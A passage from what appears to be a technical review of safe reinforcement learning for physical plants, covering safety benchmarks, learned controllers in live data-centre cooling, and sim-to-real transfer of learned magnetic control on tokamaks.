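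The zero result also depends on the car being safe once it has stopped, so the filter can approve any action that leaves the car room to brake. The filter's predictions are also easy to get right because the car is simulated.

Few plants have such a simple safe state. For a cooling plant, the nearest equivalent might be a cool room with enough chillers running to remove the largest possible heat load, but that state is safe only while the chillers and their power supply keep working. An exothermic reactor can go on heating after its feed stops. Before expecting a similar result, engineers would have to identify a safe state for each plant and show that the fallback controller can reach it in time.

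### What the scores leave out

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies report only the finished policy's return and cost, and it treats average cost over training as a separate measure. When only the finished policy is scored, a method can rank highly after thousands of collisions in training, even though Safety Gym's stated purpose was to measure safety during learning.

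Collisions in Safety Gym also do no damage. A robot that hits a pillar can carry on and may learn a great deal from the collision, while a real machine might need weeks of repairs. The single cost signal also treats one step in a hazard circle the same as one step in contact with a gremlin. In a plant, that would be like counting a compressor start and a burst pipe as equal.

A benchmark that reports only the average cost over a few episodes will also tend to make controllers with rare, severe failures look safer than they are. In ten test episodes, the controller that is unsafe throughout one episode in forty would have a 78% chance of recording a cost of zero, while the controller with 25 unsafe steps in every episode would always average 25.

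Rankings also depend on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with earlier ones under the same cost limit of 25. On a task where the Point robot has to reach a goal, their PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit, with a cost of 1.50 times the limit. OpenAI's version stayed within it, at 0.77 times the limit, and earned more reward. On the humanoid speed task, CPO stayed within the limit in all three implementations tested, but its reward ranged from 5% to 71% of PPO's.

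Ray and colleagues warn that methods for correcting individual actions can also be sensitive to how the designer scales those actions. Differences of this size make it hard to conclude much from a small gap between two methods, especially when each was trained only a few times.

Navigation tasks also lack the delays that make many plants difficult to control. A standby chiller, for example, needs several five-minute steps to start. At one step every five minutes, the 100,000 steps that Oh and colleagues allowed on Goal would take about 11 months. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical systems.

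### What would settle the disagreement

Whether a limit on average harm is enough depends partly on the kind of harm. If a vessel bursts the first time its pressure exceeds a threshold, no benchmark result could justify limiting only the average pressure. Other harms, such as overheating, are tolerable when violations are short but not when they are long. For these, it remains unclear whether policies trained under an average limit spread their violations thinly across many episodes or concentrate them in a few.

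Researchers could start to answer this by publishing the cost of every episode, during and after training, instead of only the mean. If the worst 1% of episodes had only slightly higher costs than the rest, a limit on average cost with a safety margin would probably be enough for such harms. If that 1% accounted for most of the total cost, designers would need a CVaR limit or a filter.

A more decisive test would use a plant simulator with slow responses, failures that end the run, and no safe way to stop. One learner would have a limit on average harm, with a margin, another a CVaR limit, and a third a filter whose model contained realistic errors. All three would get the same amount of data and tuning, including whatever was used to train the filter. The test should compare reward, the worst episodes, and how often the independent safety system had to step in. The filter's advantage on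 the Car tasks might shrink or disappear once its model was wrong.

Rare failures would still take a long time to measure. It takes about 3,000 consecutive episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains one. With day-long episodes on a single cooling plant, that is more than eight years, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulators or many similar plants.

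## Must the controller learn on the live plant? Data-centre cooling

Crashes in a robot benchmark do no damage, so benchmark scores cannot show whether a controller has to learn on real equipment. Cooling plants provide better evidence because Google, Meta and a team led from Tsinghua University have all used learned controllers to run working cooling equipment. They disagree about where the controllers should learn.

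Learning on the live plant could help with two problems described earlier: a conventional controller's records contain little information about settings it never used, and a frozen policy may no longer suit a plant that has changed. But experimenting in a live server room puts customers' computers at risk. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider it nearly impossible to train a policy by trial and error in a real data centre. Meta also decided against live learning because it might overheat the servers or breach service requirements.

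### From advice to direct control at Google

Google began with advice. In 2016, it and the AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators checked and carried out by hand. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But the checking took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the system could save as much without it. By August 2018, it was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes, it goes through these steps:

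1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, along with any that break a list of limits written by the operators.
4. It sends the data centre the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
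5. The local control system checks the instruction against its own limits, then carries it out.

Gasparik and colleagues list eight safety mechanisms. These include the confidence test, the double check of limits, and the operators' freedom to leave AI control at any time, after which the on-site rules take over smoothly. The local check probably matters more than the cloud check, since it still works if the cloud software fails or a message arrives corrupted. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings.

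Compared with the period before AI control, the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch and around 30% less nine months later. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the increase in savings to additional data. Part of it may be due to the weather, because nine months do not cover every season and one operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water. Gasparik and colleagues describe the system as safe but do not report the number of limit violations.

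They also do not explain whether it experimented. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* may be too strict in not counting it as confirmed reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, say the core of their algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, and their algorithm certainly learned from its own actions.

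### Daily learning in two buildings

Luo and colleagues' system is the best-documented case of a controller learning on live cooling equipment. They ran it at a university chiller plant and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand at such sites varies more than in a Google data centre because people come and go. The controller's 12 settings included water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use.

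The team had no accurate simulator. They had less than a year of records from the old controller, and each day they retrained the networks on everything collected so far. Every five minutes, the controller made a decision as follows:

1. List about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits on the commands themselves.
2. For each combination, have ten neural networks predict energy use over the next 15 minutes, as well as the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements would reach.
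3. Discard a combination if the networks' average prediction plus one standard deviation breaks a limit. (For a lower limit, subtract the standard deviation instead.)
4. In 95% of decisions, choose the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree.
5. In the other 5%, treat disagreement as a bonus, and pick at random from the remaining combinations, strongly favouring those that look promising.

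Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. If the ten networks predict 7.0 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the controller discards the combination, because the mean plus one standard deviation is 7.3 °C, which is over the limit.

An exploration rate of 5% means about 14 experiments a day, as many as the epsilon-greedy controller ran in the opening example. Epsilon-greedy chooses its experiments at random, but these have all passed a check against every limit and may save energy.

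The building's existing rules controlled the cooling until an operator flipped a switch to enable the learned controller. The rules took over again automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off, and Trane then had to re-enable it by hand. The building's control system also ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on.

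The team also used hand-written rules, rather than the networks, to decide how many chillers to run. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once in two hours, and the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes. The number of chillers running usually has the largest effect on power use. The results therefore support learning to control temperatures, flows and pumps on the live plant, but do not extend to starting and stopping compressors, which is riskier.

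For three months at each site, the learned controller and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies the university as the site with the 9% saving. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the test, so the savings might be larger compared with a typical plant. The savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran near full capacity. The tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings would probably have been lower in a hot summer.

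The commands always stayed within their limits, but the measured temperatures and flows sometimes did not. These violations were about as common under the old rules, and some limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

Luo and colleagues do not report violations separately for the exploratory decisions, the figure most relevant to the dispute. Each site made roughly 650 of these decisions, 14 a day on alternate days for three months. Even if none did any harm, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 200 is harmful, so a plant making 14 every day could still have a harmful one about every two weeks.

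Much of the work concerned operating limits and sensor data rather than learning algorithms. Building managers can recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never had to write down every limit in advance. The bound in one rule depended on six other quantities. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Engineers also found that the old rules routinely produced actions that the new limits forbade. Some sensors were stuck, some gave readings that jumped suddenly, and some used different units from the limits they were used to enforce.

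A learned controller can come to depend on a faulty sensor. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read about 1.1 °C higher than the master thermometer on the shared supply pipe, to which the limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C so that the master thermometer would read the permitted 7.2 °C. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but that assumes the master thermometer was accurate. If it was the faulty one, the controller had learned to send out water more than a degree too warm while the master reading stayed within the limit.

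### Three hours of experiments on a server floor

Live exploration can be temporary. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) explored for three hours, fitted a simple model and then used model-predictive control (MPC). They worked on one floor of a large data centre, where dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve, blow chilled air towards the servers. They aimed to keep the temperature of the cold aisles, from which the servers draw air, and the air pressure between aisles near their targets at the lowest cost.

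During exploration, every fan and valve made a random walk. At each 30-second step, its setting u changed by an amount v drawn at random from between −Δ and Δ, but never left a safe range:

u(t+1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)).

The team took the safe range from past operation and chose Δ small enough not to wear out the equipment. For a floor without past data, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

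The model that they fitted was linear:

x(t) = Σ Aₖ x(t−k) + Σ Bₖ u(t−k) + C d(t−1), with k from 1 to 5.

Here x contains the temperatures and pressures, u the fan and valve settings, and d what the controller cannot change, namely the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. Three hours provide only 360 time steps, far too few to fit a separate effect of every unit on every sensor. The team therefore assumed that each sensor responds only to nearby units and that the same pattern repeats from row to row.

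Every 30 seconds, the controller then chose the settings that minimised the predicted squared distance from the targets plus a penalty for fan and valve use. It kept updating the model, but only with observations that the model had predicted badly, so that hours of steady running would not outweigh the more useful data. The fan and valve ranges were hard limits, but the aisle temperature was only a target, which the controller could miss if meeting it incurred too large a penalty.

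Lazic and colleagues compared one day of this controller with a week of the existing PID controllers. With the same kind of temperature target, the new controller cut the cost of cooling the floor by 6%. When it controlled the cold aisles directly, it saved about 9%, partly because it could run slightly closer to the limits. The PID controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. One day is a very short test, and the team acknowledge that measuring the saving exactly would require longer tests.

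### Were the old records good enough?

The same team also fitted their model to three sets of data and let each version control the floor for about a day. The table shows fan power and water use, in the units of their objective, for periods when temperature and pressure were near their targets.

| Data used to fit the model | Amount | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves within the safe range | 3 hours | 110.2 |
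| Records of the old PID controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| A controller acting on its latest estimates, with no deliberate experiments | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The controller built from the PID records cost 7% more to run than the one built from the random moves, even though the PID records held 56 times as much data. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model fitted to such data can learn that rule without learning what the valve does.

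The controller in the last row also learned on the live plant, but it never experimented to gain information, and it cost 27% more than the one built on random moves. The gain came from the experiments, not just from collecting data on the live plant. Incoming water was somewhat warmer during that test, but this controller was also the most expensive in every band of water temperature and load.

Luo and colleagues had a more extreme version of the same problem. Their early networks predicted energy use accurately without using the settings at all, because the settings had hardly varied in the records. Accuracy on past data could not reveal this, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, at a load of around 200 tons of cooling, two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A network that predicted no change in energy use when the number of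 chillers changed would fail the test.

Choosing the networks' inputs by hand helped, but the networks still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team eventually trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, and discarded the old controller's records, which were about ten times larger. They could not measure how much this helped because the experiment was too short to run two versions side by side.

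### Training away from the plant

Meta's engineers avoided these problems by building a simulator. Most of the company's data centres use outside air for cooling. Fans push the filtered air into the server hall, and sprayed water cools or humidifies it when necessary. Since 2021, a learned policy has set the airflow in one pilot region, where the air must stay between 18 and 30 °C.

Training starts from real past conditions. The software tries many airflow settings in a physics model of the building, keeps those with the highest reward, and trains the policy to reproduce them. The physics model can also generate weather and server loads that the data centre has never had, and can model a new building that has no records.

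Meta reports that its supply fans used 20% less energy and that water use fell 4%, with temperatures always within specification. The fan saving may have required only a small change, because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed and a 7% cut in airflow would be enough. Meta's policy chose only one setting, while the building's existing system continued to control temperature and humidity, so this is a narrower test of simulator training than Loon's balloons.

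Zhan and colleagues trained a policy on records of conventional control, without a simulator or experiments. The records came from two rooms of a Chinese data centre that serves a large video-sharing site, and covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. The policy then controlled the fans and valves of up to 11 air-cooling units in each room.

Because useful data was scarce, the team built physical knowledge into the networks. One network represents the room as a graph in which each temperature sensor connects only to its neighbours and to nearby cooling units. A second network predicts the change over each time step from the state before it, and a third predicts the reverse change from the state after it. Training penalises any mismatch between these two predictions. The team call this time-reversal symmetry, but it only requires the predictions to agree and does not imply that heat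 can flow backwards. The policy maximises its estimated return, minus a penalty for departing from recorded actions and another for actions on which the second and third networks disagree.

The reward includes a penalty of ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) for each cold-aisle sensor, where T is the sensor's temperature in °C and 25 °C is the limit. Before scaling, the penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. Because it starts to rise below the limit, the policy can learn to avoid heat without any data from an overheated room. On a small test installation, multiplying the penalty by five or ten caused no violations and changed energy use little. This workable range is much wider than the one Achiam and colleagues found for their four-legged robot, perhaps because cooler air and lower fan power conflict less than running fast and staying in a narrow lane.

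The team examined each policy's proposed commands before connecting the policy. The data-centre operator then let it control four units in each room, later six, and finally all of them. Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs, so a sudden change in output took 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. The averaging prevents jerky control but also delays the response to an emergency.

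Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation, and the air-cooling units' energy use relative to the servers' was 14% to 21% lower. That safety record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one violation every four weeks.

A controller trained on records can still be unsafe. On the test installation, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit, the team compared their method with six others for six hours at each of three loads. Conservative Q-learning, which is designed to avoid overrating untried actions, saved energy by letting the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit. So did an older reinforcement-learning method designed for data centres.

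PID records were enough here, although they had produced inaccurate models for Lazic and colleagues and for Luo and colleagues. These records covered more than a year instead of a week, the networks had more physical structure, and the policy stayed close to actions that the PID controllers had taken. The policy also only had to beat those PID controllers, several of which had held their fans at nearly constant speed for long periods. The result shows that a worthwhile saving does not require experiments. Experiments might still have found a larger one, since nobody ran an exploring controller in the same rooms.

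### Unprotected exploration in a simulated hall

No operator would let a controller explore a live server hall without limits, so evidence on what would happen comes from simulation. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated a hall whose hot zone had to stay at or below 32 °C. The controller set the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. When the only safeguard was a reward penalty for overheating, it exceeded the limit over 1,000 times in 50 days under some settings, occasionally by more than 15 °C.

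A policy first trained to imitate a conventional controller caused no violations for three days. Violations began on the fourth day, when the policy started to explore. Imitation gives a safe starting point but does not make the later learning safe.

The team's system, Safari, therefore also corrects each action. Like the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, it makes the smallest change that keeps the predicted temperature within the limit, but its prediction comes from the physics of heated air:

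hot-zone temperature = supply temperature + (heat from servers) / (α × airflow).

Suppose the servers warm the air by 12 °C at an airflow of 10 kg per second, and the policy proposes supply air at 22 °C. The hot zone would then reach 34 °C. To bring it down to 32 °C, Safari could cool the supply air by two degrees or raise the airflow to 12 kg per second, but the smallest combined change is to cool the air by roughly one degree and add roughly one kilogram per second. The air then warms by 12 × 10/11 ≈ 10.9 °C, which keeps the hot zone just below 32 °C.

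Only the constant α has to be learned, and records of ordinary, safe operation are enough to fit it. A general-purpose neural network predicted unsafe temperatures well only after training on data from overheated halls, which the designer wants to avoid collecting. The simple equation assumes that the hall's temperature settles within each 15-minute period. A second version of Safari tracks the temperature as it changes, and a third also assumes that the servers' power will rise at the fastest rate in the records.

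In 50 simulated days with a simple server load, the second version of Safari exceeded the temperature limit five times. A linear correction like that of Dalal and colleagues exceeded it about 500 times, about as often as the reward penalty alone but by much smaller amounts. With loads recorded in a real data centre, the reward penalty led to 3,446 violations, the second version of Safari to 42 and the third to 18. Three-quarters of these last violations were by no more than 0.73 °C.

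Wang and colleagues concede that server load is too unpredictable to guarantee zero violations, and suggest a standby cooling unit that would blow cold air into the hot zone as a last resort. Their basic model also assumes that the air in the hall is evenly mixed, whereas a real hall has hot spots. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to halls with uneven temperatures, again in simulation. The saving over PID control was 14%, compared with 23% to 27% in the simplest cases.

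### Comparing the savings

The reported percentages refer to different things.

| System | Saving | Share of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasparik and colleagues | 12%, later about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | The period before AI control |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy of the chiller plant | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Lazic and colleagues | About 9% | Cost of cooling the server floor | PID control in a different week |
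| Meta | 20% | Energy of the supply fans | The building system's airflow setting |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14% to 21% | Energy of the air-cooling units, relative to the servers' | PID control in periods of similar load |
| Wang and colleagues (simulation) | 23% to 27% | Power of the whole data centre | The simulator's built-in controller |

In one of the rooms that Zhan and colleagues controlled, the air-cooling units' electricity consumption fell from 4.3% of the servers' to 3.4%. This saved 21% of the units' consumption, but the saving equals less than 1% of what the servers use. Most of the electricity for cooling goes to chillers and pumps elsewhere. The policy also opened the water valves slightly more, which could have shifted work to the chillers. The team compared pump speed and water temperature before and after the policy took over and saw no such effect, but they did not measure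 the chillers' own consumption.

The simulated saving of a quarter of all power looks suspicious beside these figures. Much of it came from the servers' internal fans, which slowed when the incoming air was cooler. None of the live tests reported a comparable drop.

Only Luo and colleagues switched controllers often enough to cancel out most differences in weather. Zhan and colleagues got their highest figures by comparing one to two days of learned control in the autumn with two daytime periods of PID control in May, which totalled 14 hours. In their more convincing test, they ran the learned policy for two weeks in June and the PID controllers for the next two weeks, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load.

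All the live results also come from the teams that built the controllers, usually together with the operator or a supplier. A company whose learned controller overheated a hall would have little reason to publish that. The savings are probably real, since independent teams found them with different methods, but an ordinary data centre could well save nearer 10% of its cooling energy than 30%.

Cooling systems also tolerate small errors. The racks, the walls and the water in the pipes store heat, so a slightly wrong setting takes minutes to matter and the next decision can reverse it. Luo and colleagues could accept small violations for this reason. Large errors are more dangerous. In a hall with 1,000 cubic metres of air and 550 kW of servers, about the load in one of the Chinese rooms, the temperature would rise by almost half a degree per second if cold air stopped arriving and only the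 air absorbed the heat. Racks and walls would slow this considerably, but a total loss of cooling would still leave little time to respond. The live systems had good safety records partly because their designers allowed them to make only small errors. Their record supports bounded exploration on cooling plants but is weak evidence about machines that fail within a second.

The benefit of continued learning is harder to judge. Savings grew over time both at Google and in the tests by Luo and colleagues, as one would expect if live learning helps. But Luo and colleagues say that software fixes and cooler autumn weather could also explain their results. As a compromise, Zhan and colleagues propose retraining every few months on new records, without experiments.

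### A year in matched halls

A fair trial would have to separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of experiments. Lazic and colleagues did this, but they ran each version for only about a day, on one floor and with a simple linear model. An operator with similar halls on one site could assign each of them one of four controllers:

- a conventional controller that engineers have tuned carefully
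- a learned policy that stays frozen for the year
- the same policy, retrained every month on new records but never allowed to experiment
- the same policy, retrained every month and allowed about 14 small experiments a day within a certified range

All four should have the same temperature limits and interlocks, and the three learned policies should also share a safety filter and a fallback controller. The halls would first run for a month under the conventional controller, to measure any differences between them. During the year, engineers would clean a heat exchanger, recalibrate some sensors and move servers in every hall on the same dates. If freezing is a mistake, the frozen policy should fall behind after these changes.

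The operator would need to meter everything, including the chillers and the water, and an outside body should publish the results whatever they are. Besides energy use, the results should include the highest temperature recorded in each hall, the number of compressor starts, every takeover by the fallback controller, and the hours engineers spent keeping each policy running.

One hall per controller would be too few to detect a small difference. Suppose the monthly energy use of two matched halls differs at random with a standard deviation of 5%. A year of data from one pair of halls would give the difference between two controllers to within about 3 percentage points, and four pairs would give it to within about 1.5. One pair would be enough to detect the 7% penalty for relying on old records in the test by Lazic and colleagues, but detecting a 2% benefit from experiments would take at least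 four.

If the policy that never experiments performed as well as the one that does, operators of established data centres would have no reason to allow live exploration. It would still be most justified in new halls, which have no records. Lazic and colleagues note that engineers typically need weeks to set up and test the cooling of a new floor, whereas their controller, on a floor already in use, needed only a few hours of random moves. The trial would be less conclusive about rare accidents. If four halls each ran for a year without one, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as one accident per hall every 16 months.

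## How far does training in a model carry over? Fusion experiments

Cooling plants tolerate small errors because a wrong setting takes minutes to matter. In a fusion experiment, a controller may have less than a millisecond to react, and nobody lets one learn by trial and error on the machine. Researchers train it in a model instead. Some use physics simulators, while others find these too slow or doubt their accuracy, and learn a model from records of past experiments. Some teams have reported the same policy's errors in simulation and on the machine, so fusion offers unusually direct evidence about the sim-to-real gap.

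### Why a tokamak rules out trial and error

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their nuclei. The goal is to make light nuclei fuse and release energy. Some of the coils around the vessel set the plasma's position and shape, and a controller adjusts the voltages of these coils throughout each experiment, called a shot.

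A tall plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts upwards, the magnetic forces push it further up. In one experiment on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, this instability had a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At that rate, unless the coils push back, a drift of 0.1 mm grows to 0.4 mm after one millisecond and 11 cm after five, in a vessel 51 cm wide.

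If control fails, the plasma can disrupt, meaning it loses its heat and electric current within milliseconds. The heat hits the wall, while the collapsing current induces currents in the vessel, and the magnetic field then pushes on the vessel with great force. Small research machines can survive this, but the danger grows with size. A tokamak twice as large in every direction, at the same plasma pressure, holds eight times the energy but has only four times the wall area to absorb it.

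A learner would also need far more shots than a tokamak can provide. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained policies for TCV on 1,000 copies of a simulator, each taking about five hours to simulate one second of plasma. One task took 40 hours to learn, or roughly 8,000 one-second shots. On a real machine, many of the early shots would have ended in a disruption.

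### A controller trained on the physics of TCV

In 2022, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV, published results from a learned controller that set the voltages of all 19 control coils. A conventional controller first reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, then corrects errors with several separate feedback loops. The learned policy mapped 92 sensor readings and a list of targets directly to the 19 voltages, 10,000 times a second. Each calculation had to finish within 50 microseconds, so the network had to be small. A larger network, used only for training in simulation, estimated future reward.

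The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the vessel and the balance of forces on the plasma, but not how heat and current spread inside the plasma. To compensate, the team used domain randomisation, varying the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and how sharply its current peaked within ranges seen in past experiments. They also added sensor noise, delays and voltage offsets.

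The team built safety into the training through the reward. A simulated run ended with a large penalty when it broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. The team also used penalties and early stopping to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, so that the policy could not exploit the errors. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. This was hard to simulate, so the team discouraged currents near zero instead. The policy learned to cross zero quickly with a high voltage.

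Like any penalty in the reward, these rules affected what the policy learned but enforced nothing on the real machine. They covered only the hazards the designers had thought of. Some policies used one group of coils to do the work of another, and the uneven currents put forces on the machine's structure. The team then added a reward for keeping the currents in two of the main coils similar.

Each shot began under the standard controller, which formed the plasma, and the frozen policy took over at a preset moment. In one test, the policy raised the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and then brought it back for a safe shutdown. The typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kA in its current, which ran up to 150 kA. The team had considered 2 cm and 5 kA reasonable targets for the error. Other policies held the very unstable plasma described above, kept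 control while particle beams heated the plasma, and maintained two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

This was a success for a policy trained only in simulation. The team were confident that the method would work on other tokamaks with a few changes. But they warned that their policies were not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions needs a fallback controller or an interlock.

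### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

Tracey and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses in the 2022 policies, which often settled slightly away from their targets and were less accurate than the best conventional controllers.

The offsets arose partly because the network received only current measurements and could not add up past errors, as the integral term in PID control does. The team therefore added an input, the average error in the plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation, this greatly reduced the offset in plasma current but slightly increased the shape errors. An average is weaker than the accumulated error in PID control because it does not keep growing while an error persists, so it can reduce a steady offset without removing it.

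To improve accuracy, the team made the reward stricter by penalising every shape error. Previously, errors of up to half a centimetre carried no penalty. The table shows the average shape error of three policies that had to hold a simple plasma steady for one second.

| Policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| New training software, old reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
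| New training software, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by about a quarter on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance during that shot was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy performed worse under those conditions. With one shot per policy, chance could also explain the reversal. The overall gap between simulation and the machine is much clearer, since the real error was 1.8 times the simulated one for the earliest policy and almost five times for the last. The team concluded that further gains in simulation would do little for this task until somebody narrowed that gap.

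The result was more worrying on a harder task, in which the policy had to bring two X-points close together. An X-point is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and its position determines where exhaust heat leaves. With a stricter reward, the error fell from 3.46 cm to 0.27 cm in simulation, a thirteenfold improvement, but only from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm on TCV, a twofold one. Despite this improvement, the plasma began to oscillate vertically, its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before control was lost.

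Policies also carry over poorly to targets far from those used in training, even inside the simulator. Tracey and colleagues took a policy that scored 98.5 out of 100 and tested it on holding the plasma lower in the vessel than it had in training. It scored 97.3 when the target was 2 cm lower, 84.7 at 10 cm and 33.5 at 20 cm.

### Adding heat to the simulator at DIII-D

An experiment on DIII-D, a mid-sized tokamak in San Diego, tested whether a better simulator helps. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that reads raw magnetic signals and commands 18 coils 4,000 times a second. Their simulator also models the plasma's temperature, which affects its pressure and so its shape. The lead authors work for Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company, and so have a commercial interest in the results.

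The team introduced the learned controller cautiously. It could take over near the end of a shot, after other scientists had finished their experiments. In the first test, the existing fast vertical position controller stayed on. In the next shot, the learned controller ran for three seconds, although its training runs had lasted at most one second. The team switched off the fast vertical controller partway through, and control did not get worse.

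The first controllers had trained on plasmas that cooled during each simulated run because the simulation included no outside heating. On the machine, their errors grew as the pressure rose. In one strongly heated shot, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. For the second session, the team trained new controllers on plasmas whose temperature stayed constant within a run and varied widely between runs. The new controllers' errors did not grow with pressure. Neither changes in heating power nor frozen fuel pellets fired into the plasma visibly moved its centre. The second set also had different reference shots and sensors, which may have contributed to the improvement, but the improvement appeared at high pressure, where the change in the simulator should have produced it.

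The remaining errors also seem to come from the simulator. Over 11 shots, the average deviation in shape was mostly under 1.2 cm, but the height of the X-point was typically off by about 4 cm. The errors clustered around one value, which suggests a consistent mistake in the model rather than noise. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the current near the edge of the plasma, which their training did not control.

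Correcting the simulator after a first round of real shots improved accuracy, and DIII-D could tolerate the less accurate first session. On a machine where the plasma's edge must never approach the wall, the same session might have been unacceptable.

### Learning a model from past shots

Physics simulators are slow, and the less physics they include, the more their designers have to randomise to cover what is missing. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024), Wu, Yang and colleagues replaced the physics simulator with a neural network. They selected 832 past shots from HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, set 120 aside for validation and testing, and trained the network on the rest. The network takes the last 30 milliseconds of measurements and commands and predicts the plasma's current, position and shape, as well as the coil currents,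 one millisecond later.

To simulate half a second, such a model has to run on its own predictions 500 times in a row, so small errors can build up. The team first trained the network to predict each step from recorded data, then gradually replaced more of the recorded values with the network's own earlier predictions, so that it learned to limit this buildup. Together with other changes, this cut the average error by at least 59% for every quantity.

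Training a policy inside this model took 22 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, should be able to start a new pulse as little as 30 minutes after the last one, so its operators could in principle retrain a controller between pulses.

The model was much less reliable outside the range of its training data. When the team trained it only on shots with currents of 300 to 600 kA and used it to predict a shot at 700 kA, it was wrong by about 150 kA. Adding two to four shots at 700 kA to the training data removed around 90% of the error. This is encouraging for ITER, which plans to raise its current in stages, but something else has to control the first shots at each new level, when the learned model is least accurate.

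On HL-3 itself, the learned policy set the voltages of 17 coils every millisecond. No voltage could change by more than 20 volts per step, regardless of the policy's output. A PID controller ran the shot before and after the policy did, and the two controllers' commands were blended during each handover.

The first campaign produced three usable shots, each with 100 milliseconds of learned control. The plasma often disrupted after PID control took over again. Wu and colleagues blame the conventional system, whose fast vertical control was still under development. In a second campaign, the same policy ran for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds in three shots, and none of them disrupted. That supports their explanation, although the team had also lengthened the handovers from 10 to 30 milliseconds. In either case, avoiding a disruption depended on more than the learned controller's tracking. A fallback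 controller protects a machine only if it can take over from the state the learned one leaves the plasma in. Three shots without a disruption are also very little evidence, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true disruption rate of up to 63%.

A learned model can also predict danger directly. In a 2024 paper, Jaemin Seo and colleagues trained a network to forecast tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin. This lets heat leak out, sometimes until the plasma disrupts. They used the network's forecasts to reward a policy for keeping the pressure high and the risk of tearing low. The policy chose the heating power and a target for the plasma's shape, while conventional controllers handled the coils. Wu and colleagues object that this design suits only short-term reactions. It does have a safety advantage, because a forecasting error can lead to a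 bad target, but the policy has no direct way to upset the plasma's position within a millisecond.

### Eighteen thousand shots and a steady offset

A study of plasma rotation used the largest set of records so far. Plasma spins around the ring, faster in the core than at the edge, and the pattern of speeds affects the plasma's stability. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) wanted to control the speed at every radius at once. They avoided physics simulators because earlier research had cast doubt on the accuracy of controllers trained only on them.

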